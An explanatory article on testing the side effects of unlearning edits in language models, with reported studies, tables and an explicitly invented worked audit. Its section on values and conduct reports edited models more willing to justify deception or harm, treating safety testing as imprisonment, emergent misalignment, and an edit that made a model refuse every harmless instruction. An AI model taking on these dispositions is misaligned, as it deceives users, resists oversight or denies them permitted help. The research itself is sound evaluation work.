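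The damage was slight. The validated BOLD hypotheses averaged an AUC of 0.588, so the judge ranked a pair of answers correctly about 59% of the time. On prompts from other groups, the average AUC was 0.551.

The count also depends on the judge. Across all three collections, the usual judge validated ten hypotheses in this comparison, while two other language models validated one and two. The usual judge was better at telling the models being compared apart on BOLD, so it may have detected a real difference that the others missed. Still, if two of three judges barely detect a difference, many users might not notice it either.

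The persona prompts showed no significant differences, but the test could have missed a few small ones. The judge scored 400 answers for each of the 135 hypotheses. By the approximation that Pope and colleagues use for planning, a single real difference with the same AUC as the average BOLD difference would have only about a 37% chance of passing the correction. The average AUC over all 135 hypotheses was 0.50, which is good evidence against a widespread change in the values the model expresses.

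Two features of the design can also hide differences. Answers stop after 112 tokens, so the method misses damage that begins later. The test is also one-sided. If a hypothesis describes a real difference but mixes up the two models, the judge's AUC falls below 0.5 and the method discards the hypothesis. Pope and colleagues think this may have happened on TruthfulQA, where the average AUC for this edit was 0.47.

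A validated hypothesis can still contain mistakes, since it only has to help the judge. One of the BOLD hypotheses lists as an error that the unlearned model called the American churchman Daniel DiNardo a cardinal instead of an archbishop, when he was both. The tester should therefore read some of the answers behind each hypothesis. For this edit, the method cost about nine cents in fees per hypothesis, or less than $20 for all 200.

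### Prompts built from the forget set's own words

The method can find only differences that the chosen prompts bring out. Ko and colleagues instead search for prompts they call knowledge holes. These are well-formed questions whose answers aren't in the forget set, and that the baseline answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

Their first technique is to write harmless questions around forget-set keywords, as they did for RMU. For example, if the forget set explains how to make a bomb by mixing two chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. Besides RMU, they tested three methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a forget set of 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons, which yielded 161 usable questions. One of the methods, LLMU, combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers to the forget-set prompts.

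The table gives the percentage of answers graded 1 out of 10, the lowest grade, which usually meant the answer was gibberish or incomplete. The third column is for questions from the second technique. The last two columns give scores before and after the edit.

| Edit | Keyword questions | Questions found by search | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
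| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| NPO | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

The baselines never got the lowest grade on the keyword questions. Ko and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks fail to capture this damage. That is largely true of MMLU, but the MT-Bench score fell by more than a point after both gradient ascent edits. Accuracy on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 80% to 73% with the KL penalty and to 69% with LLMU. These drops would have warned a tester that the two edits had side effects, but not how bad the damage near the target was.

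### Training a model to find failures

Ko and colleagues' second technique uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A separate language model writes a question, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge grades the result. A valid question scores 10 points if the answer is gibberish and fewer if the answer is better. An invalid question scores none. Training makes the question-writing model more likely to produce questions like those that scored well, and extra rewards for variety discourage it from repeating itself.

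The search found failures on everyday subjects. The model edited with gradient ascent repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The NPO-edited model began to explain how to catch a butterfly, then repeated "1. P".

But the 98.7% doesn't measure how often the unlearned model fails in ordinary use, because Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had earned all 10 points, which meant the model had already failed on them. For RMU, the search found 1,627 such questions. Removing those that were invalid or overlapped with the forget set left 359, and removing similar questions left 75. In the final test, 74 of these got the lowest grade. This is good evidence that the failures are repeatable, but a model that fails on one question in ten or one in a million could get the same result.

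The 75.2% figure is closer to a rate, because the keyword questions were not chosen for making the model fail. It applies only to harmless questions built around words from those 50 texts, and such questions are a small and unusual part of what people ask.

The reward also doesn't account for the baseline's grades, so the search may find questions that are hard for both models. The baseline averaged 7.3 on the keyword questions and 7.7 on the questions found for RMU, but between 5.9 and 6.2 on those found for the other three methods. Rewarding the gap between the two models' grades would suit a selectivity test better. Running the same search against the baseline would also help, since a thorough search will find questions that any model of this size answers badly.

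The searches against the three gradient-based edits found questions about food, history, entertainment and folklore, whereas the search against RMU mostly found questions about viruses and vaccines, close to its target. RMU's damage may well be more contained, but this result is weak evidence that distant subjects are intact, because searches of this kind tend to stay with whatever first earned rewards.

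The search can reveal damage that a fixed prompt set misses. Ko and colleagues tested one LLMU edit at several stages. After 600 training steps, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of forget-set prompts, and only 0.6% of its answers to keyword questions got the lowest grade. But the search found questions on which the model's average grade was 1.3. Removing the last harmful answers took 140 more steps and raised the share of lowest grades on the keyword questions from 0.6% to 38.5%.

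These results depend less on the judge than the Harry Potter results do. In a further LLMU experiment that trained all of the model's weights, three judges gave the lowest grade to between 58% and 61% of the answers to questions found by search. The edit was less consistent. Across three training seeds and three rounds of answers, the average grade on keyword questions had a standard deviation of about two points. Searching one edited model is therefore a poor substitute for searching the model the developer will release, even if both were made with the same training procedure.

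### Repairing what the search finds

An obvious way to repair a knowledge hole is to train the model on the questions it failed. Ko and colleagues tried this with the LLMU-edited model in two ways. In the first, they trained the edited model on the failed questions, using either ordinary training or a loss that reduces KL divergence, presumably from the baseline's answers. In the second, they went back to the original model, put the failed questions in the retain set and repeated the unlearning, for three rounds. They ran the search again after each repair. The question columns give the percentage of answers that received the lowest grade.

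| Model | Harmful answers on the forget set | Keyword questions | Questions found by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LLMU edit | 0% | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| Further ordinary training | 10% | 0 | 65.5 |
| Further training with KL loss | 90% | 0 | 15.0 |
| Unlearned again, round 1 | 0% | 8.1 | 87.1 |
| Unlearned again, round 2 | 0% | 65.2 | 94.9 |
| Unlearned again, round 3 | 0% | 27.6 | 91.7 |

Training with the KL loss repaired the most damage, mainly by undoing the unlearning. Ordinary training brought back fewer harmful answers, but the next search still found many failures. Repeating the unlearning kept harmful answers at zero, but each new search found about as many failures as before.

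Ko and colleagues interpret the later failures as new holes, but some may be old ones that the first search missed. Testing the earlier models on the new questions would show which. The keyword questions are clearer evidence because they stayed the same throughout. The model did worse on them in round 2 than after the first edit, even though 100 of the 161 were in its retain set.

The change in the retain set may explain part of this. The original set consisted of 817 TruthfulQA questions, and each later round replaced 700 of them with failed or keyword questions. Adding the new questions without removing the old ones might have done less damage. In any case, a developer who repairs a model after a search needs to repeat the whole selectivity test, because the old results no longer apply to the repaired model.

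### Looking for changes inside the model

A tester with access to both models' weights can compare their activations instead of their answers. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) do this in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* with a tool called MNEME, which predicts which subjects an edit has damaged.

One method runs about 200 million tokens of general text through both the baseline and the unlearned model and records the activations in one middle layer. A small network called a cross-coder then learns to rebuild both models' activations from a shared list of roughly 100,000 features, with only about 100 active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea, such as statistical significance. The cross-coder has separate weights for each model. If a feature's weights are much smaller for the unlearned model, the edit has probably weakened that feature. A language model reads the texts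 that activate each feature most strongly, describes what they have in common, and reduces the description to a subject label.

Kassem and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models, then checked whether MNEME's labels matched the MMLU subjects on which accuracy had fallen. They report accuracies of 92%, 96% and 98%, compared with 47% for random guessing, though they write "up to 95%" in the abstract. MNEME does not need the forget set, so outsiders could use it to examine an edited open model whose developer has not published the training data.

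These accuracies are hard to judge because the paper reports no other metric for unlearning. If MMLU scores fell in most subjects, labelling every subject as damaged would also be accurate. The figures for a related fine-tuning experiment seem inconsistent. Random guessing has a precision of 100%, which implies that scores fell in every subject, but MNEME's precision of 91.5% implies that in some they did not.

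The check against MMLU is also limited, because it can confirm only side effects that MMLU would have revealed anyway. If MNEME points to damage in a subject that no benchmark covers, the tester still has to write questions on it and compare the two models' answers. There may be many such leads. Anthropic warns that its own tool for comparing models can surface thousands of features in a single comparison. MNEME is therefore most useful for deciding which prompts to write.

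### Making rare changes more common

Some side effects appear on ordinary prompts but only in a small share of the answers. Standard evaluations often miss them, and users then discover them after release. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method that exaggerates the difference between the original and edited models until rare behaviours become common enough to see.

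One way to do this is to change how the next token is chosen. If the baseline gives a token probability *p* and the unlearned model gives it *q*, the tester picks tokens with probability proportional to

*q* × (*q*/*p*)^α,

where α sets the strength of the amplification. At α = 0, this is the unlearned model itself.

Suppose the baseline refuses a harmless question 1 time in 10,000, the unlearned model refuses it 1 time in 1,000, and the first token decides whether the answer is a refusal. With α = 2, the refusal's weight is 0.001 × 10², or 0.1, while the weight of all other answers stays close to 1. The amplified model therefore refuses about 9% of the time. Amplification raises the chance of seeing at least one refusal in fifty answers from 5% to 99%.

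Amplified answers come from a combination of models that nobody will release. The method also exaggerates harmless differences, and with a large α even a good edit may produce nonsense. The tester therefore has to confirm each discovery by sampling the unlearned model itself, which takes several thousand answers if the behaviour occurs once in 1,000. Amplification also doesn't help if the tester never tries the right kind of prompt. The RMU edit that broke down on the capitalised word "Challenger" may show almost no difference to amplify on prompts without that word.

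### Side effects that depend on the direction of the edit

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced RMU's random direction with one that represents a concept, such as refusal or positive sentiment. To find it, they trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of two groups of prompts, for example harmful and harmless instructions, and used its weights as the direction. The edit then trained each forget-set activation towards

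original activation + *c* × concept direction,

where *c* is a constant, and held the activations on Wikipedia text in place.

The edited models lost much of their hazardous knowledge, and their behaviour on unrelated prompts shifted with the concept. Figures are percentages.

| Concept | Behaviour measured | Model | Baseline | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmless instructions refused | Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
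| Positive sentiment | Negative film reviews labelled positive | Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 5.6 | 32.5 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA questions answered correctly | Zephyr-7B | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Naming capitals | Capitals given without being asked for | Zephyr-7B | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |

The prompt in the last row contained only a country's name and the word "Label". Dang and colleagues also list answer language among the behaviours a chosen direction can control.

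The refusal edit is the most worrying for a tester. Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction in the test, yet its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. A single free-text prompt would have revealed the refusals.

The opposite edit, which removes the refusal direction from the activations, is less conspicuous and more dangerous. It reduced the share of harmful instructions that Llama-3-8B refused from 98.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions also fell, from 58.7% to 38.4%, so a developer might call the edited model safer. The drop of almost nine points on MMLU would raise doubts about the model's general ability, but it wouldn't show that the model had almost stopped refusing.

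The random direction used in an ordinary RMU edit is unlikely to overlap much with any given concept direction. Dang and colleagues show that if an activation has *d* numbers, the chance of an overlap above ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about 2*e*^(−(*d* − 1)ε²/2). For models with *d* = 4,096, the chance of an overlap above 0.1 is less than three in a billion. Even with a million concepts, a random direction would probably not overlap that much with any of them.

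Edits with a random direction can still have large side effects. In one of Dang and colleagues' runs, Mistral-7B had to label positive film reviews as positive or negative. The baseline always gave one of the two labels, but after an edit with a random direction, 93.2% of the model's answers were neither. In another run with a random direction, this time on negative reviews, only 0.5% were neither. Dang and colleagues don't discuss the difference, which could be due to an unlucky direction, the settings of that run, or something else. Because developers choose the direction at random, repeating the edit with several directions and testing each resulting model is worthwhile.

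### Changes in values and conduct

Most selectivity tests measure knowledge, but the refusal results show that an edit can also change how a model behaves. Editing single facts can have a similar effect. Pope and colleagues used ROME to change ten facts in Llama-3-8B, mostly dates, places and family relations. One edit changed the place of death of Abel Seyler, an 18th-century theatre director, to Tirana, Albania. On the persona prompts, their search for side effects validated an average of 41 of 135 hypotheses.

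Some of the changes had an obvious link to the edits. The model often drifted into discussing politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described some American entertainers as political exiles or prisoners. More strangely, it became more willing to justify deception or harm for the sake of a large goal, and it more often treated safety testing in a closed environment as imprisonment. When Pope and colleagues measured only how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to the same statements, the average change was about 1.5 percentage points. The shift appeared in the model's explanations, which a yes-or-no test doesn't include.

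These differences were also subtle, with an average AUC of 0.626 on persona prompts. The other two judges validated about half as many hypotheses for this model, but all three ranked its changes above those of the Harry Potter edit.

Narrow fine-tuning can cause more serious changes. Earlier researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kassem and colleagues reproduced it in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, which gave harmful answers to about 4.7% of the test prompts. Training a model to write insecure code rewards a harmful behaviour, whereas unlearning mostly suppresses text, so the result can't be applied directly to unlearning. Still, it shows that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to how far the effects reach.

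With little extra work, a tester can also check for changes in conduct by asking the original and edited models to respond in full to statements about honesty, power, harm and human oversight, as in the persona prompts. The tester should also count how often each model refuses harmless requests and harmful ones. Refusing more harmless requests makes the edited model less useful, and refusing fewer harmful ones could make it more dangerous than before the unlearning.

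## A full test worked through, and how to word its result

The audit in this section is invented, including the model, the books and every result. A developer has used NPO to remove an eight-billion-parameter model's knowledge of *The Lantern Wardens*, a series of seven children's fantasy novels, and wants to tell users that the edit changed nothing else.

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) is a real precedent for the invented audit. It introduced the Harry Potter edit in which Pope and colleagues later found side effects. When asked who Harry Potter is, the edited model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. It continued the words "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball". The paper also gives scores on seven general benchmarks, such as BoolQ and HellaSwag, but none is about fantasy fiction. The invented audit adds questions much closer to the target.

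### The plan

The testers first turn the developer's statement into a testable claim: on off-target English questions, the edit changes accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the average total variation between the original and edited models is below 0.03. They will formally test this claim on two sets of prompts, near and generic, and only describe the results for a third.

The developer chose two points as the largest change it would release without telling users. The 0.03 is the total variation the testers measured when they stored the baseline's weights at 8 bits, as the developer already does in some products. A margin can also be based on the variation between training runs. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (Shen and Li, 2026) audited published image models using a margin of 1.2 points, fixed beforehand from the typical spread between runs with different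 random seeds.

| Ring | Questions | Number | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-target | Characters, plots and places in the seven novels | 300 | 71% |
| Near | Other fantasy for children, five questions on each of 300 books | 1,500 | 56% |
| Other fiction | Novels for adults, five questions on each of 240 books | 1,200 | 64% |
| Generic | Factual questions drawn at random from users' English requests in March | 3,000 | 81% |

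The generic ring has about as many questions as the testers would need if the edit lowered accuracy there by one point. The near ring is just large enough if the edit has no effect on accuracy there, after the testers account for how answers about the same book tend to change together. The retain set is general web text, and the testers have removed every question whose answer it contains.

The test measures correctness as accuracy on short written answers, because Fan and colleagues found that a model can score well on multiple-choice questions even when the text it writes is damaged. It measures distance as the total variation between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over the tokens of the baseline's answer, which is fed to both models under teacher forcing.

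The testers run the baseline twice, with the questions in a different order each time, to measure the noise floor. They also make a sham edit, which removes the history of a defunct motor-racing championship using the same method, number of steps and amount of text as the real edit. They drop motor-racing questions from every ring. All the models run on the same type of GPU at 32-bit precision and always pick the most likely token.

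*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, uses a simpler control for methods that edit activations. The control disturbs the activations by the same amount as those methods do, but in a random direction.

Before the unlearned model answers anything, the testers send the questions, ring labels, margins and scoring program to someone outside the company. The scoring program matters as much as the rest. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final number from one model's answers to maths problems, and reported accuracy on the same answers rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

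### The results, ring by ring

| Ring | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy, in points (90% interval) | Sham edit, change in accuracy | Total variation | Sham edit, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-target | 198 | 3 | −65.0 (−69.7 to −60.3) | −0.7 | 0.460 | 0.016 |
| Near | 150 | 60 | −6.0 (−7.9 to −4.1) | −0.8 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Other fiction | 54 | 30 | −2.0 (−3.5 to −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
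| Generic | 69 | 45 | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.2) | −0.5 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

When the baseline ran a second time, accuracy moved by at most 0.1 points in any ring and total variation was at most 0.001, so noise explains almost none of the differences in the table.

The edit cut accuracy on the targeted questions from 71% to 6%, while the sham edit barely changed it, so the test can detect the edit's effect. This result doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

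The changes on generic prompts are within the margins. The whole interval for accuracy lies between −2 and +2, and the upper limit for total variation is 0.021, below the margin of 0.03. But the interval for accuracy excludes zero, so the edit probably made the model slightly worse at everyday questions. The developer can call the change negligible but can't say that nothing changed.

The sham edit produced a total variation of 0.012, compared with 0.020 for the real edit, which suggests that roughly 60% of the shift would have followed from any NPO edit of this size. This is only an approximation, because the two edits may have moved the probabilities in different directions. Accuracy is too coarse to separate the two edits. When the testers compare the edited models question by question, the real edit scores 0.3 points lower than the sham, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +0.3. The full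 0.8-point drop counts against the margin, regardless of how much of it the sham edit would explain.

**The result for other fiction is unresolved.** The interval runs from a negligible loss of half a point to a loss of 3.5 points, which is beyond the two-point margin. Shen and Li use the same third verdict for any interval that crosses their margin. More questions would narrow the interval, but if the true drop is very close to two points, no practical number of questions will be enough to tell which side of the margin it falls on.

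**The loss on the near questions is outside the margin.** Even the smallest loss in the interval, 4.1 points, is twice the loss the developer agreed to call negligible. The baseline answered 840 of these questions correctly and the unlearned model answered 750, a net loss of about one correct answer in nine. The sham edit lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, so most of the loss comes from what the real edit targeted.

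Real edits can show a more extreme version of the same pattern. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports perplexity ratios for Llama-3.1-8B after RMU removed hazardous knowledge. The ratio was about 10,000 on text about the target and about 100 on harmless text from the same fields, but 1.0 on general Wikipedia text.

The developer can either add other children's fantasy to the retain set, repeat the edit and test the new model with fresh questions, or release this model with a claim that excludes other children's fantasy and says why. The weaker claim, that the edit changed off-target answers less than on-target ones, holds in every ring, because total variation was 0.460 on target and at most 0.071 elsewhere.

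### What a follow-up search adds

The testers then look for failures that the rings could have missed. They write 400 harmless questions around words from the forget set, such as "lantern" and "warden". They also give both models the openings of sentences about real people, because Pope and colleagues found side effects of the Harry Potter edit mainly on prompts of that kind.

The testers cannot confirm any difference on the sentence openings. Pope and colleagues warn that their method looks at typical answers and may miss rare failures, so this result adds only a little reassurance. The other search finds that the unlearned model repeats one word over and over on 22 of the 400 questions, all containing "Warden" with a capital letter. One of them asks what the Lord Warden of the Cinque Ports does. The baseline answers all 22 sensibly.

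To estimate how often users would see this failure, the testers draw 500 new requests containing the capitalised word from a full year of logs. The unlearned model breaks down on 45 of them, or 9%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 12%.

If one request in 20,000 contains "Warden", the 3,000 generic questions had little more than a 1% chance of including one that fails. Most users will never see the problem, but a prison service that used the model every day would see it often. The developer should tell such customers about it.

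### What each level of evidence supports

The developer could have stopped at any stage of this audit and published the results it had. Suppose it had started with a pilot of 20 questions drawn at random from the log, and no answers flipped between right and wrong. The edit flips 3.8% of generic answers, so a pilot of that size has a 46% chance of showing no flips.

| Evidence | Overclaim | What the developer can say |
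|---|---|---|
| Pilot of 20 generic prompts | "The edit does not affect unrelated questions." | "None of 20 randomly drawn questions went from right to wrong or back. The true share could be as high as 14%." |
| 3,000 generic prompts | "The edit removed the series and nothing else." | "On factual questions from our English request log for March, accuracy fell by 0.8 points (90% interval 0.2 to 1.4), within the two-point margin we set in advance. We have not tested subjects close to the series." |
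| 6,000 prompts in rings | "The edit is selective, with minor effects on similar books." | "The change on generic questions was within our margin. On other children's fantasy, accuracy fell by 6.0 points (4.1 to 7.9), which is outside it. For other fiction, the test could not decide." |
| Rings plus a search | "We searched for side effects and fixed the wording of our claim to cover the only one." | "As above. We also searched with 400 questions built on words from the series. The model sometimes breaks down on the capitalised word 'Warden', in about 9% of requests that contain it. There may be other triggers we did not find." |

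The first overclaim treats a lack of visible change as proof that nothing changed. The second makes a claim about all subjects, but the evidence covers only what users happened to ask about in March. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) uses "resolution" to mean whether an evaluation separates general knowledge from knowledge near the target's boundary. It says a credible evaluation needs to cover both.

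The third overclaim uses "minor" in place of a number that readers could have judged for themselves. A parent choosing a reading assistant for a child may care more about the six points lost on children's fantasy than about the whole generic ring. The word "only" in the fourth overclaim is unjustified because no search can rule out further failures.

All four statements are about one edited model. Repeating the edit with another random seed may give different results, and a confidence interval based on sampling questions doesn't cover that variation. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) notes this limitation in its own results, which come from a single training seed. Averaging over several models can also mislead. Shen and Li replaced certain stored statistics in released image models, left the trained weights alone, and measured how far each model's published accuracy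 on the forgotten data moved. For one unlearning method, the average change was within their margin, but the accuracy of eight individual models moved by more than the margin. Their mechanism doesn't exist in today's language models, but an average can hide differences between models for any unlearning method. "NPO is selective" would therefore be another overclaim, however well this one model did.

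### A checklist for someone else's claim

Most published claims report less detail than this audit does. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance or included the individual answers on the tasks it relied on. Singh notes that this doesn't make any of the claims false. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly says unlearning reports should distinguish a test the model failed from one that nobody ran. A missing item in the list below is likewise a reason for uncertainty.

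| Look for | If it is missing, readers can't tell |
|---|---|
| Reference model | Whether the comparison hides damage from earlier edits or includes the effects of other training |
| Source of the prompts | Which prompts the result covers, and whether the tester chose ones that were likely to pass |
| Overlap with the retain set | Whether the model kept its knowledge or merely practised those answers during the edit |
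| Decoding settings | Whether differences come from random sampling, rounding or a changed prompt template |
| Noise floor | How many of the differences would appear if the baseline ran twice |
| On-target effect | Whether the edit did anything at all |
| Number of independent prompts | Whether 1,000 prompts test 1,000 facts or 50 facts in 20 wordings each |
| Interval or margin | Whether "no significant change" means a small change or a small test |
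| Worst cases | Whether a good average hides some prompts on which the model breaks down |
| Released outputs | Whether gains cancelled losses, and whether another scorer would reach the same result |

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) give enough detail to check how much the test overlaps with the retain set. Their dataset of lesser-known historical facts has 400 questions on knowledge the model should keep. The unlearning methods train on these questions and are then tested on reworded versions of them, so a good score is weak evidence about facts outside the 400. For their second benchmark, on famous people, they trained some of the methods, including their own, on retain texts that differ from the test questions. They give this difference as a reason why those methods retained less there.

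The same paper also shows why worst cases matter. Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every rewording of the question, but for retained facts they average over six rewordings. The average suits their purpose of measuring general knowledge of a subject, but a selectivity test needs more detail. Suppose the baseline answers every rewording correctly. If an edit makes the model fail on one rewording of every retained fact, the average falls by a sixth, as it would if the model had completely lost a sixth of the facts. Listing the results for each fact would show which had happened.

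*K-Bench* is a useful example because it states both its margin and its number of prompts. Yu and colleagues allow a change of up to five percentage points in how often the agent reveals details it should still know. To compare twenty published methods, they used 200 questions about retained details for each edited model. By the usual formula, an equivalence test with 200 questions would have 80% power only if the edit flipped no more than about 6% of the results. With more flips, the true change could easily exceed five points even if the observed change was smaller.
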